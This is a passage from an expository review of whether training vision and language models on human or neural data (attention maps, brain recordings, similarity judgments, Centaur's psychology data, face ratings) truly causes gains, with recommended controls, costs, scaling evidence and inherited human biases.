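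In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human cues caused the gains. They trained both methods with reversed importance scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1, and with random scores, which either stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
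|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The original model scored 40.1% on the test set and 84.0% on the training set. All eight versions in the table did significantly better on the test set, but the human versions did not differ significantly from the controls. The human versions and the controls also tended to succeed on the same questions. The human version of HINT and each of its controls were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions.

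Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra term makes the model forget the answer frequencies of the training set. Suppose 70% of yes/no answers are "no" in training and 70% are "yes" in testing. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. The second model scores 20 points higher, even though neither uses the images.

The detailed results fit this explanation. Training accuracy fell in every version. Nearly all the improvement was on yes/no questions, where HINT's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human maps and to 67.2% with reversed ones. On questions about numbers, which often require finding and counting objects, it rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% with human maps. On VQAv2, where answer frequencies do not change between training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

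If forgetting is enough, a penalty with no maps at all should also work. The researchers tried the loss

L = BCE(p, a) + λ·BCE(p, 0)

where p is the list of scores that the model gives to the possible answers, a is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. The second term pushes every score toward zero, even that of the correct answer, so it contains no information about the image. Test accuracy was 48.2% when the researchers applied this term to all the training examples, and 48.9% when they applied it to a fixed 1% of them.

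They also measured how often a correct answer was wrongly grounded, meaning that the region that most influenced the answer was not among the three that people considered most relevant. Even with human cues, this was true of 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. The controls did worse, so the human cues did direct the models toward relevant regions to some extent, but the better grounding did not lead to more correct answers.

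VQA-CPv2 is an unusual test because a model can score higher just by becoming less confident in answers that were common in training. The models did rely less on a shortcut, but they did not need human maps to do so. Human attention maps could still help in other tasks, such as the driving tests described earlier, where random maps would be an equally useful control.

### Shuffled recordings

With brain data, the corresponding control keeps the recordings but assigns them to the wrong images. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) used V1 recordings from three anaesthetized monkeys that had been shown 956 images. They trained the shallow network CORnet-Z to classify CIFAR-100, and added a loss term that rewarded correlation between the network's features and the neural responses after each had passed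 through its own small network.

The real recordings raised accuracy from 47.4% to 52.3%. Shuffled recordings gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of 52.3%, so at least nine tenths of the gain did not depend on which image had produced which response. Random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the recordings gave similar accuracy, as did standard random noise. On ResNet-50, a stronger network, the real recordings raised accuracy by only about half a point.

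Training on real recordings had a clearer advantage under adversarial attack. Pirlot and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Under weak and moderate attacks, the network trained on real recordings was more accurate than the one trained on shuffled recordings. At much higher strengths, the network trained on random noise overtook the one trained on real recordings, but by then no network could recognize the images. A single-step attack is a weak test, so this advantage might not hold under stronger attacks such as PGD.

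The mouse study gave a mixed result. When Li and colleagues shuffled the similarity matrix, roughly half of the protection against attacks remained. The median change needed to fool the network was 0.0030 in the L∞ norm and 0.11 in the L2 norm.

The best evidence that the neural data caused the gain comes from Safarani and colleagues, whose network gained no robustness from shuffled responses. In that study, better prediction of the neurons was associated with more robustness, and this effect was about 200 times smaller with shuffled responses.

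These studies may disagree partly because shuffling affects different losses differently. Safarani's network had to predict each neuron's response. Once the responses are shuffled, the best guess for any new image is the neuron's average, which a readout can give without using the image, so the extra term does little to change the network's features. In Li's method, a shuffled matrix assigns a similarity to every pair of images, so it can still push the features toward the same overall spread of similarities. Pirlot's loss might reward a network for learning to tell the 956 images apart, even when the responses are random.

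A shuffled control that has no effect is therefore less informative for response prediction than for similarity matching. It rules out the possibility that just any second task would have helped, but targets don't have to come from a brain to be useful. Safarani's group also made a network robust by training it on targets from an artificial network.

### Pixels in place of mouse neurons

Replacing the neural targets with ones computed without biological data can be a stricter control than shuffling, because the new targets still relate meaningfully to the images. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) repeated the mouse experiment with similarities calculated directly from the images. Each image was treated as a list of pixel values, the mean was subtracted, and the cosine was taken for each pair. These similarities correlated at 0.83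 with those from the model of the mouse neurons, so much of the structure in the neural target was already present in the pixels.

Using these similarities as targets gave some protection against noise and against the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large change that fools the network and gradually shrinks it. However, they did not protect against adversarial changes designed for another network. The researchers then simplified the targets:

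- 1 if the pixel similarity is above 0.8
- −1 if it is below −0.8
- 0 otherwise

Two photographs with a pixel similarity of 0.85 should have nearly identical representations, while two with a similarity of 0.5 should have unrelated ones. A network trained with these targets became about as robust to noise and to both attacks as one trained on the mouse data.

Both networks also failed against SimBA, an attack that makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that reduce the network's confidence in the correct class. This is only weak evidence that the two targets work in similar ways, because neither network did better than an ordinary one against SimBA.

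The thresholded targets probably work by smoothing. A slightly altered image has almost the same pixels as the original, so a network trained on these targets should represent the two almost identically. Attias and colleagues found that their networks relied more on coarse patterns than ordinary networks did and were protected mainly against changes in fine detail. They note that earlier work found the same reliance on coarse patterns in networks trained on neural data.

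The mouse data did make networks more robust, but pixel similarity, computed with a few lines of code, could replace them. It may not be able to replace recordings from later visual areas or human similarity judgments. Photos of a cow in a field and a cow on a beach can have very different pixels, so pixel similarity could not teach a network that they belong together. A fair substitute for data about meaning would also have to contain some information about meaning, such as class labels or similarities between captions.

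### AligNet with an unaligned teacher

AligNet needs a different control because its students learn from a large image-and-caption model. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the distillation with the same teacher but skipped the step that fits the teacher to human judgments. These students still learned from ImageNet triplets and from everything the teacher had learned from images and captions, so the difference between the two versions shows what the human judgments contributed. The table gives agreement with people for three of the seven students.

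| Student | Test | Before training | Unaligned teacher | Human-aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | THINGS | 34.9% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-B | Levels, coarse-grained | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B | Levels, fine-grained | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP | THINGS | 43.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | Levels, coarse-grained | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| SigLIP | Levels, fine-grained | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
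| DINOv2 | THINGS | 51.2% | 49.5% | 62.1% |
| DINOv2 | Levels, coarse-grained | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2 | Levels, fine-grained | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |

The human judgments improved agreement in every row, but their share of the gain varied. For ViT-B, the unaligned teacher produced about half of the gain on THINGS and nearly four fifths of the gain on fine-grained triplets. DINOv2 agreed less with people after learning from the unaligned teacher, so its whole gain depended on the human judgments. This is probably because the unaligned teacher scored only 44.2% on THINGS, below DINOv2's original score. The human-aligned version of every student also matched people's uncertainty better, since its uncertainty correlated more strongly with their response times on every type of triplet.

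It is less clear that the practical benefits depend on the human data. Students of the unaligned teacher showed much of the same improvement at classifying images from one example per class. On the BREEDS tests, the teacher itself improved when Muttenthaler and colleagues trained it on the AligNet triplets, and some students outperformed it on one of the four benchmarks. The researchers see this as a sign that the human data mattered more than the teacher's knowledge. This argument is indirect, and a student can outperform its teacher without any human data, as ViT-B did on THINGS, scoring 47.5% to its teacher's 44.2%. Comparing students of the aligned and unaligned teachers on BREEDS is a more direct test.

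The researchers also asked people to judge cases in which an AligNet model and an unaligned one disagreed. People's judgments correlated strongly with the AligNet model's but not with the unaligned model's, and every participant agreed more with the AligNet model. Using such cases is an efficient way to compare two models, because you can't tell from images on which they agree which model is closer to people. The check is good evidence that the human data changed the representations in the intended direction, but it did not test whether this made the model more accurate or robust.

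### A checklist of controls

Anyone who claims that human data improved a network should compare it with these alternatives:

1. Shuffled data, with the human or neural data assigned to the wrong inputs. This keeps their overall statistics but breaks their connection to particular images or texts.
2. Random targets, and a penalty with no targets. The penalty that pushed all answers toward zero is an example of the second.
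3. A cheap substitute that fits the inputs, such as pixel similarities, a map that always marks the centre of the image, or a general list of positive and negative words.
4. The same teacher and the same extra images, without the human data.

Researchers should also put the same effort into tuning every version. In Pirlot's main comparison, the best weight for the extra term was 0.5 with real recordings and 0.75 with shuffled ones, so testing both at 0.5 would have disadvantaged the shuffled version. If researchers try 20 settings for the human data and only one for the control, the best of the 20 may beat the control by chance. They should choose the settings on data separate from the final test.

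The results can then follow several patterns:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All controls match the human data | The gain comes from regularization or extra training, as in visual question answering. |
| Shuffled and random data fail, but a cheap substitute works | The targets have to fit the inputs, but they don't have to come from people or animals. |
| The unaligned teacher matches the human-aligned one | The teacher's knowledge or the extra images explain the gain. |
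| The controls produce part of the gain | Only the remainder is evidence for the human data. |
| The human data win on one measure only | The claim should be limited to that measure, as with the gaze data that improved alignment but not accuracy. |
| The human data beat every control | The human content probably caused the gain on this test. |
| A control beats the human data | The human content may be misleading the network. |

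Researchers should compare the network trained with human data directly with each control, not only with the original network. Suppose the original network scores 50%, the version with human data 53% and the shuffled version 51.5%, each with a standard error of one point. The difference between any two scores then has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The version with human data scores more than two standard errors above the original network but only about one above the shuffled version, so more training runs would be needed to tell whether the human content made a difference.

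## Capability cost, scaling and further training

Training on human data may make a network worse at something else, even when controls show that the data caused a gain. Developers also need to know whether a larger network would have become as human-like without the data, and whether the gain lasts through further training.

### What CogAlign gained and lost

General-purpose models have many skills, so they are useful for testing whether training toward human-like representations weakens any of them. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents CogAlign, a method that trains vision-language models on odd-one-out judgments from THINGS, with a written reason for each choice.

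The people who made the judgments gave no reasons, so the researchers inferred them. They used an existing statistical model of the 4.70 million judgments, which describes each object by 66 numbers. Each number measures a property such as "food-related" or "metallic or artificial". The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the usual softmax gives the choice probabilities for a triplet. The researchers removed one property at a time and calculated

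Δ_d = |p(i, j) − p₋d(i, j)|

where p(i, j) is the probability of the person's choice, which left objects i and j together, and p₋d(i, j) is the same probability without property d. They took the property with the largest Δ as the reason.

Suppose objects have only two properties, food and redness. A strawberry has the values (1.5, 1), a cake (1.5, 0) and a red toolbox (0, 1). The model rejects the toolbox with probability 0.72. Removing the food property lowers this to 0.21, a difference of 0.51, while removing redness raises it to 0.83, a difference of 0.11, so food counts as the reason.

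A language model then wrote up to 200 words about the three objects in terms of the chosen property. Its prompt did not include the person's choice of odd one out, so the text does not always lead to that answer, which a template added afterwards. For a corset, bacon and a piggy bank, the property was food. The model wrote that a piggy bank might hold savings for buying food but has no real connection with it, and that a corset has none either. The template then added that the corset was the odd one out.

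Another AI model graded a sample of these rationales and judged that 93% relied on the assigned property, but only 73% were factually correct and 70% were logically valid. Rationales from a different language model led to almost the same agreement with people (56.5%, compared with 56.8%).

The training set had 309,329 examples, of which 80,000 were odd-one-out judgments with rationales. The rest were general image tasks, such as captioning and answering questions about documents. The researchers included them to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. The table gives results for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, measured in billions of parameters. MMMU has questions from many academic disciplines, and MMBench covers a range of visual skills. The original models reasoned step by step before answering the odd-one-out questions.

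| Size | Odd-one-out, before | Odd-one-out, after | MMMU, before | MMMU, after | MMBench, before | MMBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.37% | 56.81% | 48.44% | 51.56% | 82.96% | 81.39% |
| 8 | 52.28% | 56.99% | 50.67% | 54.22% | 83.91% | 83.86% |
| 30 | 55.38% | 56.21% | 53.22% | 57.56% | 87.44% | 83.86% |

MMMU scores rose at every model size. MMBench scores fell at every size, though only very slightly for the middle model. The largest model had the largest drop on MMBench and the smallest improvement in agreement with people.

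The detailed MMBench results show larger changes than the averages. Accuracy on spatial relationships fell by 17 percentage points in the smallest model, 4 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. Accuracy on the physical properties of objects rose by 8, 16 and 3 points respectively. This might be because the 66 properties describe what objects are like, not where they are.

The rise on MMMU is weak evidence that human judgments improve reasoning, because about three quarters of the training examples came from the general tasks. Those tasks include questions about documents and other images with text, which are probably closer to MMMU than choosing between objects such as bacon and a corset. Learning to write an analysis before answering could also have raised the score.

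E and colleagues did test other forms of supervision. Training Qwen2.5-VL on people's choices alone changed its agreement with those choices from 56.6% to 56.2%, while adding the rationales raised it to 59.3%. But these comparisons covered only the odd-one-out task. To find out what caused the rise on MMMU, one would have to train the same models on the general examples alone, after removing the 10,682 that come from DreamSim, a collection of human similarity judgments.

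### Which vision tasks gain and lose

The DreamSim judgments, also known as NIGHTS, are the basis of a broader study of costs. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned five vision models and a combination of three models on them. Each judgment concerns a reference image and two variations of it, which differ in such things as pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only triplets on which six to ten people all agreed about which variation was more like the reference. The loss is

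L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where d is one minus the cosine similarity to the reference. If the distances are 0.30 for the chosen image and 0.32 for the other, the loss is 0.03. It reaches zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05.

The researchers then compared each model with its original version on several kinds of task. The table counts every combination of model, dataset and score.

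| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
|---|---|
| Finding the same item of clothing in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Dividing an image into labelled regions | 16 of 20 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

Classification performance fell by up to 6.7 percentage points. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that images that look alike to people can belong to different fine-grained categories, so representing them more similarly makes those categories harder to separate. On medical and satellite images, the changes were mostly small and included both gains and losses. The abstract in the paper mentions the classification loss, but the abstract on the conference's page lists the gains without it.

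The effect of tuning depended heavily on the source of the triplets. The researchers repeated the tuning with 13,900 triplets from each of three sources other than NIGHTS. Triplets from THINGS made the models worse at counting and at finding clothing. Triplets built from ImageNet classes, without human similarity judgments, had little effect, as did those from BAPPS, a set of judgments about distortions such as blur. The gains from NIGHTS on these tasks therefore did not come merely from extra training on triplets. With NIGHTS, performance at finding clothing rose quickly and declined after about 1,000 steps, but stayed above the original model's.

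The harm from training on THINGS does not contradict AligNet's gains in classification, because Sundaram's group trained on the judgments directly, without a teacher, which had also worked badly in the AligNet experiments. Making representations more human-like does not always reduce accuracy, since the neural harmonizer raised both accuracy and agreement with humans. Developers may need different human data, or none, depending on whether they want a model to count objects or identify flowers, for example.

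### Whether larger models become human-like anyway

In their 2022 comparison of vision models, Muttenthaler and colleagues found little sign that networks become human-like enough through growth alone for developers to avoid these costs. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with agreement with human judgments on THINGS. Among networks with the same architecture, agreement varied considerably with the training objective, but architecture made little difference when the objective was the same.

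More varied training data helped, but only up to a point. After a linear transform was fitted to human judgments for each model, models trained on images with captions scored between 60% and 61.5%, against a ceiling of 67%, whether they had learned from 400 million images or 6.6 billion.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives further evidence that the objective matters. Small networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes agreed with the THINGS judgments better than any other network in the comparison. THINGS suits such networks, and they might do worse on a test of finer distinctions.

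Size does seem to help with other kinds of human behaviour. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used 86 representations to predict people's choices as they learned new tasks, and large models were among the better predictors. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and fitted two curves:

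S_behaviour = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

S_brain = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

Gokce and Schrimpf's curves relate the computation used in training to alignment scores, which have a maximum of 1. For behaviour, ten times as much computation closes 13% of the remaining gap between the score and 1, so halving the gap takes about 100,000 times as much. The brain score never exceeds 0.48, however much computation is used. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Within that range, adding data helped more than adding parameters. The best use of ten times the computation would be about five times as much data and twice as many parameters.

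The behaviour score compares which objects networks and primates confuse, and it closely tracked classification accuracy. A network could score well without representing dogs as more similar to fish than to cars. This may be why size helped on this score but not in the comparison by Muttenthaler's group.

The evidence on brain activity is less consistent. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) varied model size, amount of training and image type within one family of models, DINOv3. All three affected the models' similarity to human brain activity, and the largest models with the most training on human-centred images scored highest. Similarity to the prefrontal cortex took considerably more training to appear than similarity to early sensory areas.

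However, some gains from model size may come from how similarity is measured. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that compared trained language models with untrained ones that had the same number of features. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) reports that similarity scores with fMRI data changed with model size, but the scores expected by chance changed almost identically, because the models' activity and the brain's both vary smoothly over time.

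According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the best vision models now match a person's brain at least as well as another person's brain does, as measured by linear prediction. This measure can therefore no longer show whether an even larger model is more brain-like.

In vision-language models, the effect of size on agreement with people may depend on the prompt. When E and colleagues asked the original Qwen3-VL models for an answer without reasoning, agreement fell from 41.5% for the smallest model to 37.1% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest model agreed with people most. After training on the human data, the CogAlign versions all scored between 56% and 57% regardless of size, well below the ceiling of 68.7%. The researchers suspect that the limit comes from their method, which gives only one reason per choice and used about 2% of the available triplets.

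### Why later training can undo the effect

Developers often train a network further after aligning it, for example by fine-tuning it for a product or using reinforcement learning. If they leave out the human-alignment term, the new loss doesn't penalize a return to the old representations.

Suppose a single parameter θ controls how human-like a network is. The task loss is θ², the human loss is (θ − 1)², and both have a weight of 1, so training settles at θ = 0.5. The developers then drop the human term and continue training with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies θ by 0.8, so after ten steps it is about 0.05. If the new task's loss did not depend on θ, θ would stay at 0.5. The human data's effect can therefore last without any protection, as long as the later task's loss doesn't favor reversing it. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, a shortcut that earns reward can return even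 if the human data had suppressed it.

One protection is weight anchoring, which adds a penalty on movement away from the aligned parameters θ_a:

L = L_new + μ‖θ − θ_a‖²

In the example, a μ of 1 would hold θ at 0.25, half its aligned value. AligNet's weight penalty has the same form but pulls towards the parameters from before alignment. To protect the alignment, developers would have to change the penalty to pull towards the aligned parameters once alignment is complete.

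gLocal gives an idea of how much a simple anchor can preserve. When Muttenthaler and colleagues kept the penalty that holds the transform close to the original features but left out the separate term for local structure, 73.7% of images kept their nearest neighbour, nearly as many as with the full method. The drawback of an anchor is that it resists every change to the parameters, including those that the new task needs.

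Data mixing keeps some human data in the later training, which amounts to keeping the human-alignment term, usually with a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.25, θ would settle at 0.2. Mixing lets the parameters move freely as long as the network still agrees with people, but it protects agreement only on the kinds of inputs that the human data cover. CogAlign instead used mixing to protect general skills while the model learned from human judgments.

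Developers could also repeat the alignment after each round of other training. In the example, ten steps on the human loss alone would take θ from 0.05 back to 0.90. The task loss would then be 0.81, compared with 0.25 when the network trained on both losses together. The result depends heavily on which stage comes last and how long it runs. Sundaram found that performance declined after 1,000 steps, which is a reason to keep alignment rounds short.

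### Measuring what survives

Existing measurements of alignment before and after further training don't establish how long the effect of human data lasts. Gokce and Schrimpf fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on adversarial examples for ten passes through the data. Alignment with brains and behaviour improved about as much as the scaling curves predicted for the extra computation. These networks had never trained on human data, so the experiment couldn't test whether its effect lasts.

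The Gaze-Guided Reasoner comes closer to testing whether alignment survives further training, since its gaze alignment rose during reinforcement learning without gaze data. But that alignment was measured in the image coordinates the model wrote, not in its internal representations. In most of their tests, Sundaram's group froze the networks and trained only small additions to them, so those tests cannot show whether alignment would survive further changes to the networks' parameters.

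None of these studies removes a human-alignment term and then tracks both representations and robustness through further training. An experiment could do this with three copies of one network. The first would train with human similarity judgments, the second with shuffled judgments, and the third without the extra term. Researchers would then drop the term and give all three the same further training, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, updating the whole network each time.

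At each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, researchers would measure agreement with people on new images, accuracy on the new task, and accuracy on images that break a known shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. As a precedent, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) tracked similarity to brain recordings throughout the training of one family of language models and one of vision models.

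A useful summary is the share of the original advantage that remains at step t:

r(t) = [A_human(t) − A_control(t)] / [A_human(0) − A_control(0)]

where A is a score and step 0 is the moment when the term is dropped. Suppose agreement is 60% with human data and 48% with shuffled data at step 0, and later 54% and 50%. The remaining share is 4/12, or a third. Looking only at the first network would suggest that half of the advantage remained, because the control also became more human-like during the later training. The same formula applies to robustness, as long as the human data gave an advantage to begin with.

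If agreement disappears but robustness remains, the network does not need human-like representations to stay robust, though they may have helped it learn better features earlier. If agreement remains but robustness disappears, the network has probably learned to use the shortcut without reorganizing its representations. If both decline, they may depend on each other, or the new training may be damaging them separately. Repeating the experiment with an anchor or with some human data mixed in would help distinguish these explanations. If preserving agreement also preserves robustness, but the same protection does not keep the shuffled network robust, the human-like organization is probably contributing to the robustness.

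## Human biases the network takes over

If later training preserves a network's agreement with people, it also preserves any mistakes the network learned from their responses. A human-alignment term rewards the network for matching those responses, whether they reflect knowledge, a misconception or the way researchers collected them.

### Why agreement cannot separate knowledge from error

Suppose people rate how dangerous mushrooms are on a scale from 0 to 10. One red mushroom should be rated 2, but its colour alarms people and their average rating is 6. If f is the network's rating, the loss (f − 6)² is lowest at f = 6, so training moves the network toward this mistake just as it would toward a correct answer. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the mistake. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, averaging 100 of them reduces the random error to 0.2 but leaves the shared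 error of 4.

A task loss with correct labels pulls the network back:

L = (f − 2)² + λ(f − 6)²

This total is lowest at f = (2 + 6λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2.8 for λ = 0.25 and 4 for λ = 1. The network takes over λ/(1 + λ) of the human error, which is a fifth for λ = 0.25 and half for λ = 1. If the labels come from people who make the same mistake, the task loss does not correct it.

Researchers cannot detect these biases from a high alignment score, because a model that reaches the noise ceiling has also matched the errors people share. A comparison with shuffled data can show that the human data changed the network's ratings, but not that the new ratings are right. To check whether they are right, researchers need a standard that does not depend on the same judgments, such as a chemical test for toxins.

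Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, AligNet. They write that perfect alignment "may not always be desirable for a technical system" because human judgment contains flaws and contradictions. They suggest that future work look for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections.

### Memory limits and centre bias

Some human behaviour compensates for limits that a network does not have. For example, in the eye-tracking experiments by Sarch and colleagues, the model that followed every fixation also copied people's habit of looking back at things, which people do partly because their memory is limited.

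Other biases come from how researchers build a dataset. A common one in attention data is centre bias, where human maps favour the middle of the image. Das and colleagues compared their human attention maps with an artificial map that marks the centre of every image. The average rank correlation was 0.458, although the artificial map contains no information about the image or the question. Maps from different people correlated at 0.623, and maps from the question-answering models of the time correlated with human ones at 0.25 to 0.26. The researchers suggest that the people who wrote the questions tended to ask about prominent objects, which are often in the middle.

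A loss that rewards agreement with such maps therefore also rewards a network for marking the centre. To see how much this mattered, Das's group removed every human map that correlated positively with the central one. The score of a general model of where people look, which ignores the question, fell from 0.497 to −0.063. The best question-answering model's score fell from 0.264 to 0.114, which put it ahead. The test is severe because most of the remaining maps avoid the centre, but it shows when a score depends on position alone. For training, researchers could subtract the average map from each human map, so that the target contains only what is specific to that image.

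### Centaur and errors of reasoning

The largest attempt to train a model on human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. *Nature* published the final version as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, transcribed into text. The researchers started from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, left its parameters unchanged, and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. The loss counted only the words that recorded a person's choice, so training rewarded the model for predicting what the person did, whether or not it was sensible.

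The table gives the average negative logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to people's actual choices, so lower is better. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
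| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A value of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a 64% probability to the choice a person made, and 0.58 means 56%. Centaur's internal activity also predicted fMRI recordings better than Llama's did, even though Centaur was not trained on brain data.

Predicting people this well includes predicting their mistakes. In one of the experiments, the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and the player may find treasure on either. Suppose the first ship flies to the second planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who plans ahead switches to the second ship, which is more likely to go back there, while one who just repeats whatever earned a reward takes the first ship again. *Taming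 the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, calls the second strategy suboptimal and describes the human error profile as the range in how much different people rely on it. When Binz's group let Centaur play on its own, its runs covered the same range, from pure planning to pure repetition.

In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because the original participants had shown the same weakness, though it would be a defect in a model used to forecast the behaviour of software.

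These errors don't necessarily spread to the model's other work. Centaur did about as well as Llama on general benchmarks, and better on some. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that Centaur completes a story about someone in an experiment rather than taking part itself, just as a novelist can write a gambler's bad bets without making them. The danger arises when developers use the model's prediction of what a person would choose as advice on what to choose.

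Several critics doubt that Centaur reproduces human behaviour as well as these scores suggest. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict a person's next choice well from their earlier ones and still behave differently on its own. In one of their tests, the first of two options paid off 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds reversed after 50 trials. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting choices generated by a standard learning formula, not by people. When it made its own choices, it adapted less than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test with a hidden rule that changes without warning, it kept applying the old rule, or lost track of the right one, substantially more often than people did. Training on human choices can therefore leave a model making a human kind of error more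 often than people do.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model needs to understand the task to predict people's choices. On four tasks that Centaur had predicted especially well, they replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. Centaur did not follow it, and still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they removed all the text except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two. Its predictions were best with the original text, so it did use the context, but part of its success comes from regularities in the sequence, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Those regularities are real features of human behaviour, but they reveal little about how people solve the task.

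Centaur also lacks some human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but training on them evidently did not give the model this limit. Developers therefore have to test for each human weakness, because they can't predict which ones a model will take over from its human training data.

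### Stereotypes in face judgments

When people judge faces, there may be no correct answer for their responses to approximate. In *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022) collected 1,020,000 ratings of about 1,000 computer-generated faces on 34 attributes. These included visible attributes, such as hair colour, as well as trustworthiness, intelligence and belief in God. They then fitted weights to a network's features to predict the average ratings. For most attributes, the predictions explained between half and four fifths of the variation.

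The faces do not belong to real people, so there is no actual trustworthiness to measure. A high score for trustworthiness means only that the model has learned what makes a face look trustworthy to the raters. The researchers state that such ratings reflect the raters' shared biases and stereotypes. They aimed to study these impressions, but a company could use the same model to screen job applicants.

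Comparing the model's output with real outcomes might not expose the error either. Impressions of faces influence elections and criminal sentences, so a model that copies voters' stereotypes may predict who wins. *A Set of Distinct Facial Traits Learned by Machines Is Not Predictive* (2020) notes that these impressions are not known to predict any objective measure of ability, performance or personality.

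A network can learn social categories from people's similarity judgments even when nobody asks for those categories. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, trained a network on 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of 4,921 photographed faces. The network received no labels for race, gender or age, but it developed separate dimensions that corresponded to "male", "female", "Black", "white", "East Asian", "elderly" and other groups. Two more dimensions corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, although the researchers had told participants to ignore expression. These dimensions could help someone check whether a photo collection is diverse. In a network that ranks job applicants, though, they would make a rule based on race easier to learn.

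### What averaging over people hides

Most human-alignment terms treat everyone as one average person. Andrews's group instead learned a separate set of weights for each of its 1,645 annotators. For annotator a, the similarity of faces i and j is

s_a(i, j) = Σ_d m_ad² w_id w_jd

where w_id is face i's value on dimension d, and m_ad, between 0 and 1, is how much the annotator relies on that dimension.

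In a simplified example, faces have one dimension for age and one for femininity. An older woman is (1, 1), a young woman (0, 1) and an older man (1, 0). An annotator with weights of 0.9 for age and 0.3 for femininity gives the older woman a similarity of 0.81 to the older man and 0.09 to the young woman, and so picks the young woman as the odd one out. An annotator with the opposite weights picks the older man. If the two kinds of annotator are equally common, averaging makes these two similarities equal, which matches neither kind of annotator.

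Real annotators also differ consistently. On 1,000 new triplets, with 22 to 25 judgments each, always giving the most common answer would match 65.5% of individual judgments, which is the usual noise ceiling. The model with personal weights matched or exceeded this ceiling because it used each annotator's identity. Part of what researchers treat as noise is therefore stable disagreement between people. Andrews and colleagues found that annotators' social and cultural backgrounds influenced their judgments. The review *Face evaluation* (2025) describes the importance of such individual differences as a development that Todorov did not foresee in a 2008 paper, although a few researchers had drawn attention to them.

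When most participants come from one group, the average rating mainly reflects that group's habits. The participants in the 2022 study of face impressions were mostly white, and Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* reports that they found faces with whiter complexions and larger smiles more familiar. A network trained on these ratings would learn what these participants find familiar and apply that standard to everyone.

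### How far the remedies go

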